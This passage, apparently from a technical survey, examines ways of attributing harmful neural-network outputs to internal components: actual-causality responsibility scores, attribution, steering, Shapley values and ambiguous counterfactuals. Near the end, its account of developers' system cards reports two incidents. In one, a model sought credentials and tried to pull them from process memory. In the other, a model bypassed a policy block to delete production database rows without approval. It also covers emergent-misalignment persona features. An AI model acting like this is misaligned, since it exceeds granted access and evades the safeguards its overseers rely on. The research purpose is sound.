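Turning the suppressor off for one step makes the robot brake fully in that step, changing its acceleration by 2 metres per second squared. The effect is large if we measure only the next action, but the drive then restores the speed, and the robot loses only about 5 centimetres of progress.

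Turning the suppressor off for the whole episode isn't enough either. The robot slows until the drive pushes as hard as the brake pulls, which happens when $4(1 - v) = 2$, or $v = 0.5$. It still reaches the person, 1.6 seconds later than before, so the suppressor is not a but-for cause.

In the last row the investigator also holds the drive at 0, its value throughout the actual episode. Nothing now opposes the brake, and the robot stops after about a quarter of a metre. So the suppressor is an actual cause, with $X = \{s\}$ and $W = \{g\}$, and its degree of responsibility is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. Ko counts a component once even if the investigator changes or holds it at many steps. The suppressor would score 1 under the original Chockler-Halpern formula, because holding the drive at its actual value doesn't count as a change, so $k$ is 0.

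The hazard latent scores 0 because changing it makes no difference while the suppressor is on. The drive also scores 0, because it was idle and could only have made things worse. But Ko points out that a repair has to address both the suppressor and the drive. If an engineer looked only at the scores, they would fix the suppressor and the robot would still hit people. Ko calls such a cause a persistent fault. The contingency that produced the score is therefore as useful to the engineer as the score itself.

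Existing methods give conflicting answers about this robot. Probing, which reads information out of activations without changing them, shows that the network had registered the person, but not why it failed to brake. Masking the person in the camera image changes nothing, because the suppressor was blocking the brake anyway. Steering, which pushes an activation along a chosen direction at every step, cannot prevent the incident through the suppressor, because stopping the robot would require $s = -1$ and $s$ cannot go below 0.

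Ko examines six families of methods, and none meets all four conditions. With most of them, investigators intervene at one step, measure an immediate effect, and decide in advance what to hold fixed, which mainly leads them to miss causes. Every family that uses interventions can also produce false causes if the interventions set unrealizable values. Ko attributes these problems mostly to badly posed questions and much less to the tools. The example gives this some support, because holding the drive at 0 is itself a form of activation patching, with activations from the original run copied into the new one.

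The paper has no experiment on a real model, as Ko acknowledges. Its example is also easier than a real case would be, because Ko built the fault in and knew where the backup was. In a real robot model, the backup could be any of millions of latents, including ones that were inactive during the incident. The decisive run also forces the robot into a state it would never enter by itself, moving slowly while its drive stays idle. Ko accepts that such verdicts weaken as the counterfactual departs from what happened. Ko suggests testing whether a method finds the right components by planting faults with known causes and backups in a network, though the planted faults would have to resemble natural ones for the test to be fair.

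### Ranking faulty code

Outside neural networks, researchers have already used the score to find faults. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama et al., 2026) presents SoftRex, a tool that ranks pieces of a program by their responsibility for a failed test. SoftRex treats each piece of code the test runs as a variable. It intervenes by making a small edit, such as deleting a statement or replacing a number, and then reruns the tests. A piece of code scores highly if few other edits are needed alongside its own to change the outcome of the failed test.

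The tool relaxes the harm condition. An edit gets full credit if the test now passes and reduced credit if the test still fails but in a different way, for example with another error message. With three accompanying edits, the score is 1/4 for a pass and about 0.14 for a different failure. The final ranking also includes two corrections:

$$\max_m\ \frac{\mathrm{Resp}(m)\cdot V(m)}{1 + \lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(m)}$$

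where $m$ ranges over the edits to that piece of code. $V(m)$ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, which penalises edits that wreck the program. The distance measures how much the edit changes the code's meaning, as estimated by a language model trained on code, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested SoftRex on 827 real Java bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection. They compared it with eight older formulas, which all ranked code from the same edits, and BLMu was the best of the eight.

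| Ranking method | Fault ranked first | Fault in top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftRex with both corrections | 103 | 301 | 0.349 | 48.1 |
| Responsibility alone | 50 | 284 | 0.269 | 45.9 |
| BLMu | 89 | 270 | 0.304 | 45.6 |

The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the fault's position, so it rewards methods that put the fault near the top. SoftRex leads on that measure and on both counts of bugs, though its mean rank is slightly worse than BLMu's. Responsibility alone ranks the fault first much less often, and six of the eight older formulas beat it on that count. It is good at finding the general area of a fault, but it often gives many statements the same score. The corrections break these ties.

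There are two reasons to be careful with SoftRex's lead. First, it comes from a single program, the Closure compiler, where SoftRex ranked the fault first for 14 bugs and the eight older formulas did so for none. On the other sixteen projects, SoftRex and BLMu each ranked 89 faults first, and BLMu put more faults in the top ten, 268 against 246. Second, every edit in this comparison changed a single line and was made without any other edit, so $k$ was always 0, and the raw score for any one failed test could only be 1, 1/2 or 0. The comparison therefore did not test the counting of contingencies, which distinguishes the Chockler-Halpern score from simpler measures.

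A smaller experiment tested SoftRex's own search, which can edit several places at once, on a sample of bugs from four projects. It needed about 2.6 times fewer edits and ranked the fault first for 10 bugs, compared with 11 when SoftRex used the single-line edits. Its mean reciprocal rank was slightly better on two projects and far worse on the other two, falling from 0.482 to 0.018 on one. So the evidence for counting contingencies is weak even for ordinary software.

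### Ranking parts of an image, and obstacles on a track

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies a related score to neural networks but does not examine their internal components. Its tool, ReX, splits an image into four random rectangles, masks every combination of them and checks whether the network still gives the same label. It then splits the rectangles that mattered and continues until they contain fewer than ten pixels. ReX repeats this from 20 random starting points and averages the results into a map of pixel scores. It then adds pixels in order of their scores until the network gives the original label again.

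ReX uses what Chockler and colleagues call sufficient responsibility. A pixel's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of pixels that includes it and is just enough to produce the label. This score and the original can rank the same cases in opposite orders. If the network needs both of two regions to recognise a bus, each has a sufficient responsibility of 1/2, but each is a but-for cause and scores 1 by Chockler and Halpern's formula. If either region alone is enough, each has a sufficient responsibility of 1 and an original score of 1/2. ReX's success therefore supports the original score only indirectly.

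ReX did work well on ordinary photographs with an older type of network. It needed 3.3% of the image on average to reproduce the label, while the best of eight other tools, which had access to the network's internal layers, needed 4.9%. When Chockler and colleagues pasted black patches onto the photographs, about 97% of the area ReX selected lay outside the patches. ReX needed much more of the image for a vision transformer, which has the same basic architecture as a language model: 14% to 22%, depending on the dataset.

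*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) is the application closest to an incident investigation. It analyzes 32 simulated crashes of a car steered by a neural network to find which obstacles on the track explained each crash. The method removes obstacles, reruns the simulation and estimates each obstacle's responsibility. Searching in order of responsibility, with a final step to discard unnecessary obstacles, gave explanations as small as those from an exhaustive search. With 15 obstacles and a suitable number of trial runs, this search took a median of 399 simulations, compared with 1,152 for the exhaustive search.

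Elimelech and colleagues also had trouble with the harm condition. Removing one obstacle sometimes made the car crash into a different one, so an investigator who recorded only "crash" would have concluded that the first obstacle was irrelevant. They require the user to say which crashes count as the same failure, such as those involving the same obstacle. They also exclude obstacles the car had not yet detected when it crashed.

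Researchers have applied the score to input features of a classifier (*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, 2026) and to the actions of several agents working together (*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, 2022). But SoftRex, ReX and the car study share an author, Hana Chockler, so much of the practical evidence comes from one group.

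### Parts that can be changed independently

SoftRex, ReX and the car study all use the simplest kind of causal model, in which separate inputs determine one outcome. Editing a line of code, masking a pixel or removing an obstacle leaves the other lines, pixels or obstacles unchanged. An investigator can therefore combine interventions freely, without deciding how one part should respond to a change in another.

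Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption for images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values because photographs show real objects, but covering one pixel does not alter the others, just as a person who walks in front of a bus does not change its colour. Navaratnarajah and colleagues are less confident about code, and say their flat model probably simplifies a program's causal structure.

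The assumption can produce spurious causes when it is false. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* includes a case study of a US food assistance programme, in which a household's circumstances affect one another. Ignoring those dependencies more than doubled the median number of causes reported for a prediction, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the study's causal model.

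The parts of a neural network are designed to depend on one another, so changing an attention head in one layer can change every later layer. The Halpern-Pearl definition can handle this, as it does with the two rock throwers, but the investigator then has to decide which later units may respond and which to hold fixed, and that decision determined the result in the robot case.

The neurons in a feed-forward layer at one token position all read the same residual stream and don't feed one another, so changing one leaves the others unaffected. An investigator who treats only those neurons as variables has the same flat model that ReX uses. But a backup that responds to a repair, as the robot's drive does, has to come later in the computation than the part it replaces. A model of one layer has no variable for the backup, so the investigator cannot hold it fixed.

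### Scores for the inside of a large model

Nobody appears to have published Chockler-Halpern scores for the internal units of a large model. The script proposed on the page *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* was still unwritten in May 2026. It was meant to ablate everything except the candidate component, then gradually restore the other components until the output depended on the candidate.

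Some papers refer to responsibility but don't compute the Chockler-Halpern score. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) treats hidden neurons as variables in a causal model and ranks their responsibility for misbehaviour by the size of their causal effect. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses ablation and a second attribution method to rank the heads and neurons it calls responsible. *CRAFT* (2026), which has "causal responsibility" in its full title, selects attention heads in medical models by scaling their activations across many samples.

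The closest related work is *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), which studies attention heads in GPT-2 small and two larger language models. GPT-2 small has heads that copy the right name into a sentence, and backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables them. In the usual test, the backups look more important than the main heads, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14. *Slaying the Hydra* repeats the test while holding sets of later components at their original values, as Ko does with the robot's drive. The main heads then score higher than the backups, 1.16 against 0.60.

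This shows that the idea behind Ko's query can work in a real language model and can reverse a ranking. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used their method to select heads for a task, holding every eligible later head fixed made the selection worse on all three of their measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-1.7B it improved one measure and worsened two. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which sets out the underlying approach, describes its result as a graded measure of responsibility. However, the numbers for the attention heads are effect sizes averaged over many prompts, not counts of how many things had to change before one particular output depended on a head.

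Yavuz comes closer to such a count. One question was who the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King* is, and the correct answer was Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with values recorded while the model was naming the main character, Simba. This made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that the smallest one that changed the preference had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B.

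Yavuz does not turn these sizes into scores, but doing so is simple. If the 12 neurons are the only variables, the recorded values are the only alternatives, and the investigator holds nothing else fixed, each neuron in a smallest subset scores 1/4, 1/7 or 1/8, depending on the model. Across all the questions, the smallest subset ranged from one neuron to eight, so the highest score for an answer would range from 1 down to 1/8. These figures depend heavily on the choice of 12 neurons. Yavuz picked six for their measured effect on the answer and six for their estimated effect.

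## The case for measuring effects instead

Yavuz tested 4,096 subsets to cover just 12 neurons, and the autoencoder that OpenAI uses has about two million latents. Many researchers use a method that takes less computation. They change one unit at a time, or estimate the result of doing so, and record how much the output changes, which gives an effect size instead of a count of contingencies. Effect sizes also show that unit 3 in the three-unit network contributes less than the others, which the degree of responsibility does not. Engineers can also use effect sizes to find repairs, such as suppressing a unit if doing so makes harmful answers rarer.

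### Average causal effects and persona features

A unit's effect on a single run is the difference between what the output actually measured and what it measures after an intervention on the unit. Averaging over many inputs gives the average causal effect:

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\,Y_u - Y_u(h_i \leftarrow v)\,\big]$$

where $Y_u$ is the measurement on input $u$, $h_i$ is the unit's activation and $v$ is the replacement value. In 2022, *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* used a version of this average to choose which hidden neurons to repair. OpenAI and Anthropic have since measured the effects of latents and other directions in much larger models, usually by steering.

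In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used steering to study a side effect of training that researchers call emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car repair. The model then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions.

To find the features behind this change, Wang and colleagues measured the average activation of 2.1 million latents on 44 test prompts before and after the training, and kept the 1,000 whose activation had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with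 it raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 57%. Steering the badly trained models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment.

The toxic persona latent ranked tenth by increase in activation, and the other nine latents on the final list ranked between 31st and 573rd. The nine latents with the largest increases did not make the list. So a large change in activation is a poor guide to a latent's effect, and a shortlist based on it can leave out important causes. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking latents, also aims to separate the latents that cause the behaviour from those that only accompany it.

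### How latent attribution works

Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted a better shortlist, and one that didn't require a second model for comparison. They start from mean ablation. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, and let $d_i$ be the direction of latent $i$, scaled to length 1. The dot product $a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation points in that direction. Let $\bar a$ be the average activation over a large collection of prompts. Mean ablation changes the vector to

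$$a_t' = a_t - \big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\,d_i$$

The new vector has an average amount of direction $i$ and is otherwise unchanged. For simplicity, this treats a latent as a direction and ignores the autoencoder's encoding step.

Next they need a measure of the effect. Let $C$ be the completion, meaning the answer the model wrote, and let $L = -\log P(C)$ be its log-loss, which rises as the completion becomes less probable. The exact effect of the ablation is

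$$\Delta L = L(a_t') - L(a_t)$$

A positive value means the answer would have been less likely without the latent's contribution. Measuring this directly takes a separate run for each latent, which is too much computation for two million latents.

A first-order Taylor expansion avoids those runs by treating the loss as a straight line near the actual activation. If $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, then

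$$L(a_t') \approx L(a_t) + g_t \cdot (a_t' - a_t)$$

Substituting the expression for $a_t'$ gives the attribution of latent $i$ at token $t$:

$$\Delta L \approx -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big) = \delta_{i,t}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give $a_t$ and $g_t$ for all tokens of the prompt. After that, each latent needs only two dot products.

Suppose the gradient along a latent's direction is −0.2, the latent's projection is 5 and its average is 1. The attribution is then $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$. By this estimate, returning the latent to its average would multiply the answer's probability by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45.

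Dupre la Tour and Mossing prefer attribution over the gradient alone because of the second factor in the formula. The gradient picks out latents that could push the model towards the answer, whether or not they were active. Attribution gives a latent no credit if its activation was at its average. It can also credit a latent for being unusually inactive if more activity would have made the answer less likely, since both factors then change sign.

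In the last step, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take a bad completion and an acceptable one from the same prompt and subtract the acceptable completion's attribution from the bad one's. This reduces the influence of whatever the two completions share, such as their subject and grammar. They average the differences over the tokens of the prompt and over all the pairs, and keep the 100 latents with the largest averages.

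### One latent behind two kinds of bad answer

The first study used 35 pairs of completions from the model trained on bad health advice. Many of the top 100 latents were linked to words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". The second study used 148 pairs from a different model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing then checked the lists by steering. They suppressed each latent in the misbehaving model and amplified it in a well-behaved one. In both studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could change the behaviour than an equally long list based on changes in activation, and its average effect was larger. This is good evidence that the formula finds useful latents, since the steering tests did not rely on the straight-line approximation.

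The same latent came first in both studies. It is most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produces aggressive, inflammatory answers, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Amplifying it in the well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. An engineer would want to know that the two behaviours have a common cause, but Chockler-Halpern scores would reveal this only if someone computed them for many incidents and compared the results.

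### Whether those latents caused a particular answer

Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend attribution over the gradient for estimating which latents "actually caused a given completion". The averaging over pairs already makes that use doubtful for any one answer. The way they build the pairs raises a second problem. Both completions follow the same prompt, and the method examines activations only on the prompt's tokens. The model computes those activations before it writes the first word of its answer, so they are identical in the good run and the bad run. The difference in attribution therefore simplifies to

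$$\delta_{i,t}^{C} - \delta_{i,t}^{C'} = -\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $C'$ is the acceptable completion. The provocative latent was exactly as active on the prompt when the model behaved well. It can help to explain why a bad answer was likely, but it cannot explain why the model gave the bad answer on one occasion and the good answer on another. The random draws of tokens made that difference.

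The latent could still be a but-for cause of the bad answer. An investigator who had the random seed could test this by lowering the latent and replaying the run. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead sampled new completions, which shows how a latent changes the rate of bad answers.

Steering a well-behaved model is even further from the original incident. It shows that amplifying a latent can produce the behaviour, as with the increases of 53% and 40%. Suppressing a latent in the misbehaving model comes closer to testing whether the behaviour depended on it. The two tests can give different results, as OpenAI found with latents that bad-advice training had made less active. Restoring the latent whose activity had fallen most, which is linked to the model's usual helpful manner, brought misalignment below 1% in every badly trained model. But suppressing many of the latents that could restore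 good behaviour caused little misalignment in the original model. OpenAI describes these as protective features and the persona latents as drivers.

The type of harm also matters. The painkiller answer is at fault for a factual error, a false statement about a dose. When Wang and colleagues graded different kinds of misbehaviour separately, steering with the toxic persona latent led to illegal recommendations 54% of the time but to no factual errors. Of the ten latents, one for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors most often, at a rate of 22%. The models trained on bad health advice made factual errors at rates of 83% and 84%. An investigator who blamed the painkiller answer on the toxic persona latent because it has the largest overall effect could easily be wrong.

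### Where the straight-line estimate fails

The Taylor expansion works only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the approximation is poor on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. A model that is almost certain to give a harmful answer can be on such a plateau.

The three-unit network shows how large the error can be. Suppose it now gives the harmful answer with probability

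$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s-1)}}$$

where $s$ is the sum of the activations. With the actual sum of 2.1, the probability is 0.99998 and the curve is almost flat. Zeroing unit 1 lowers the sum to 1.2 and the probability to 0.88, which raises the log-loss by 0.127. A straight-line estimate from the starting point predicts an increase of only 0.00015, which is more than 800 times too small.

Integrated gradients, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest for such cases, averages the gradient at many points between the baseline and the actual activation. For unit 1 alone, it gives the correct effect, 0.127. But correct single-unit effects can still be misleading, because zeroing units 1 and 2 together raises the loss by 7.0, while their separate effects add up to only about 0.25. Each unit looks unimportant on its own because the others are enough to keep the harmful answer likely. Approximating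 single-unit effects more accurately cannot solve this, since the investigator has to change both units at once to see their joint effect.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests how much the straight-line shortcut matters in real models. It scores methods by how well their top-ranked attention heads and feed-forward layers reproduce a model's behaviour. On four grammar tasks, multiplying the input by its gradient scored between 1.10 and 1.26, almost the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored 0.14 each time, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. An investigator therefore can't assume that the shortcut is safe on one task because it worked on another.

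Agreement between attribution methods is not much reassurance either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained small classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2 small's latents. They used integrated gradients, a one-step gradient method, and SHAP to estimate how much each latent contributed to the classifiers' outputs. They then steered GPT-2 itself with the same latents and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

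With the more complex classifier, the rankings from the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. They did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. Part of this gap may come from the design, because the attributions explained a classifier while the interventions changed the language model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid that mismatch by using the gradient of the language model's own loss.

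Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared attributions for individual sentences with attributions averaged over many sentences, using ablation to measure the actual effects. Among the latents active in a sentence, the averages were at least as good at predicting the size of an effect. They were worse at predicting its direction, with correlations of −0.44 and −0.31 with the measured effects, compared with weak positive correlations of 0.09 and 0.14 for the individual attributions. Averaging can therefore produce a reasonable list of latents that usually matter but still get the direction of a latent's effect wrong in a single incident.

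They also edited sentences to see whether attribution could find the latents whose activations had changed. Attribution scored 0.79 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment, but only 0.52 when they removed a sentiment word, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If an answer was harmful because a protective feature stayed inactive, attribution might well miss that feature.

### Effects in developers' own reports

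Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing how it tested the model. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions experiments with autoencoder latents and attribution graphs, which Anthropic calls practical tools for investigating behaviour. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Anthropic sometimes used gradient attribution to identify causally important latents, and that it used steering to investigate real incidents.

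In one incident, an early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit the signed result, but lacked the necessary credentials. It searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Anthropic generated new continuations of this transcript while steering with a latent for unsafe and risky code. This comes much closer to investigating a single event than an average over 35 pairs does.

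Pushing the latent down made the model search for credentials less often, because it pursued the task by ordinary means. Pushing the latent up had the same effect, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and its wrongness, so a moderate amount leads the model to consider the action and a large amount leads it to refuse. In some other cases, moderate amplification did make the bad behaviour more frequent, before stronger amplification led to refusals.

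A single effect size cannot describe this latent. A linear estimate from the gradient would predict that raising and lowering the latent have opposite effects. An investigator who had only tried raising it might have concluded that it protects against credential theft, and missed that the search also depended on the latent staying at least as high as it was. Any effect size should therefore be reported with the replacement value that produced it.

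Anthropic was less successful at explaining how training had changed the model's behaviour. The effects of individual latents often changed during training, so the researchers could not attribute a change in behaviour simply to a latent becoming more or less active. OpenAI's 53% and 40% should be treated with caution for the same reason, since they come from a different model from the one that misbehaved.

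Later cards rely more on a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, uses it to look for signs that the model was thinking about how a grader would score its work. The researchers could not find such signs with their autoencoders, and suspected that the autoencoders lacked the relevant latents or that their method of interpreting latents was inadequate. Attribution can only rank the units it is given, so it cannot score a latent that the autoencoders lack. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and do not by themselves show that the model acted on what they describe. To test for an effect, Anthropic steered a related version of the model against grader awareness. It mainly found changes in presentation, such as the model flagging fewer minor decisions as judgement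 calls.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an incident in which a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows of a production database, and the model used a workaround without asking. Its translated activations from just before it acted suggested that it believed the user had already approved, although the transcript contains no approval. That belief is a plausible explanation for the deletion, but the card's account of the incident includes no intervention on it, so the account does not show that the model would have stopped without it.

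### Four scores for three units

The original three-unit network, with a plain threshold of 1, allows an exact comparison of these measures. Its activations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the only permitted intervention is to set a unit to zero.

One further measure, the Shapley value, divides the total effect among the units. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the output is harmful when only the units in $S$ are active, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ units in a set $N$, the Shapley value of unit $i$ is

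$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the same as switching the units on one at a time, in every possible order, and counting how often unit $i$ is the one that makes the output harmful. Here the output becomes harmful as soon as any two units are on, so the second unit switched on always makes it harmful. Each unit comes second in two of the six orders, which gives it a Shapley value of 1/3.

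| Measure | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the sum when zeroed alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | How hard the unit pushed towards harm |
| Harm averted when zeroed alone | No | No | No | Whether removing the unit would have been enough |
| Shapley value of the harm | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | The unit's share of the harm, averaged over all orders |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How few changes are needed for the unit to become decisive |

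The first row contains the most information. The effects add up in this network, so anyone who knows the three effects, the actual sum and the threshold can work out every other row without running the network again. Nobody could recover the effects from the other rows. The effects also show which repair is safest. Zeroing units 1 and 2 lowers the sum to 0.3, well below the threshold. Zeroing units 1 and 3 leaves it at 0.9, where a slightly different input might bring the harm back, yet the responsibility score rates the two repairs as equally good.

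This advantage depends on finding a quantity in which the units' separate effects add up to their joint effect. They do in the sum, but in the log-loss the separate effects of units 1 and 2 came to only a small fraction of their joint effect. In a large language model, the investigator isn't given a suitable sum. The choice between effect sizes and contingency counts therefore depends partly on how strongly the units interact in each case. Measuring units one at a time is enough when they interact weakly, but strong interactions require testing combinations.

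Shapley values take combinations into account and can distinguish units that the responsibility score cannot. Suppose the activations are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6. Unit 1 is now enough by itself, and so are units 2 and 3 together. Each unit still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each becomes decisive after one other change. But unit 1 makes the difference in four of the six orders in which the units can be added, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These values fit the repair problem better here, since both of the smallest repairs include unit 1.

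The Shapley value has the opposite weakness when a single change would be enough. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a Shapley value of 1/6, although any one of them could have reversed the result. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1, from which an investigator can see that changing one vote is enough. In the 11–0 election, each voter has a Shapley value of 1/11, and the responsibility score falls to 1/6. A company looking for one component to disable would learn more from the responsibility score, or from the but-for test alone, but it would need something like the Shapley value to divide the harm among components in shares that add up to the whole. Computing the Shapley value exactly also means testing every subset, which takes at least as much computation as searching for contingencies.

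All four rows of the table also depend on replacing activations with zero. Suppose the investigator uses mean ablation instead, and each unit's average is 0.5. Zeroing two units averted the harm, but replacing all three with their averages leaves the sum at 1.5, which is still enough to cause it. No unit is then a cause, so every degree of responsibility and every Shapley value is 0. The effects on the sum become 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, which makes unit 3 appear to have been suppressing the harm.

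## The case that the counterfactuals are ill-defined

Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros left the three-unit network with no causes of the harm, although the input, the weights and the harm had not changed. A sceptic can argue that this problem affects every score. Each score depends on a claim of the form "if this unit had been different, the harm would not have occurred", but an activation of 0.9 could have had infinitely many other values. If the claim holds for some of those values and not others, and nothing in the network determines which one to use, the claim is neither true nor false until someone picks a value.

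Suzy also had many alternatives to throwing her rock, such as keeping it in her pocket, dropping it or handing it to a passer-by. If Billy doesn't throw either, the bottle survives in all of these cases, so a model can treat them as the single value "did not throw". The objection is that investigators usually can't group the alternatives to an activation in this way, because those alternatives have different effects.

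### Total cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) use an invented medical example to explain the problem. Researchers conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol is made up of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
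|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium could produce either of the two middle rows. The rate of heart disease in the whole invented population is 0.48, so the same manipulation could reduce the risk to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the total doesn't determine the values of the components that affect heart disease.

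They suggest that a researcher asked what medium cholesterol would do could report both probabilities, weight them by how likely each combination is, or reply "can't tell". Giving only one of the two probabilities would be misleading, but a randomised trial would do that, and its results wouldn't show that they depended on the diet or drug it used. Observing people who already have medium cholesterol doesn't help either, because 61% of them in this population have heart disease, a rate that neither way of setting total cholesterol would produce.

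The ambiguity also depends on the outcome. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that both middle rows give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Setting total cholesterol to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but not on another disease that depends on HDL alone.

### "Had the model not represented deception"

Suppose the investigators of the painkiller answer find a pattern of activity that usually accompanies misleading answers. They ask whether the model would still have recommended the dangerous dose if it had not represented deception. Many different activations would count as not representing deception, just as two combinations of HDL and LDL count as "medium" cholesterol.

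A two-dimensional example shows the effect on the score. Suppose unit A has the activation (3, 4), and the investigators use the first coordinate as their measure of deception. Unit B has the activation 1, and the only alternative they allow is 0. The output is harmful if A's two coordinates and B's activation add up to at least 6. The actual sum is 8, so the output is harmful. The investigators also recorded A's activation during three honest answers as (1, 5), (2, 1) and (0, 2).

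One could remove deception by setting the first coordinate to zero or to 1, its average over the honest answers. One could also replace the whole activation with the nearest honest one, (1, 5).

| Way of removing deception | New activation of A | Sum | Sum with B also at 0 | A's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the first coordinate | (0, 4) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Set it to its average | (1, 4) | 6 | 5 | 1/2 |
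| Use the nearest honest activation | (1, 5) | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Zeroing the coordinate prevents the harm, so A is a but-for cause. Using the average leaves the output harmful unless B changes too. Using the nearest honest activation leaves the output harmful even if B changes, so A is not a cause. The last two methods give the first coordinate the same value but produce different results because one of them also changes the second coordinate. Effect sizes also depend on the method, since the sum falls by 3, 2 or 1.

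Allowing all three replacements doesn't remove the choice. The Halpern-Pearl definition asks whether some permitted alternative would have prevented the harm, so A would score 1 because of the first row alone. An ordinary counterfactual about removing deception is more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that "if an intervention set $X$ to $x$, $Y$ would be $y$" is true only if $Y$ takes that value under every such intervention. Two of the three replacements leave the output harmful, so the statement "without deception there would have been no harm" is false. A could therefore have the highest possible score even though removing deception would not reliably have prevented the harm.

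Allowing any value would be worse. Mueller calls an activation counterfactual if the component would not naturally take it on the given input. If the investigators allowed all such values, they could set B to −2, which lowers the sum to 5, and B would also score 1. In a network that adds its activations, every unit would then be a but-for cause of every harm.

### Changing one thing and nothing else

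The philosopher James Woodward has tried to say what makes a change a proper test of causation. In the encyclopedia's version, an intervention $I$ on $X$ tests whether $X$ causes $Y$ only if it meets four conditions:

- $I$ alone determines the value of $X$, and the usual causes of $X$ no longer affect it.
- $I$ does not affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$.
- Nothing that affects $Y$ by a route bypassing $X$ also causes $I$.
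- $I$ leaves all other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except those that lie between $X$ and $Y$.

A drug trial with a placebo effect breaks the second condition. Giving the drug makes patients expect to recover, and the expectation helps them even if the drug does nothing.

Overwriting a single neuron easily meets all four conditions, but they are harder to meet when changing a feature that shares neurons with others. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), networks can represent many more features than they have neurons, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) notes that changing one feature can also change the influence of others with similar directions, which makes the effect of steering ambiguous.

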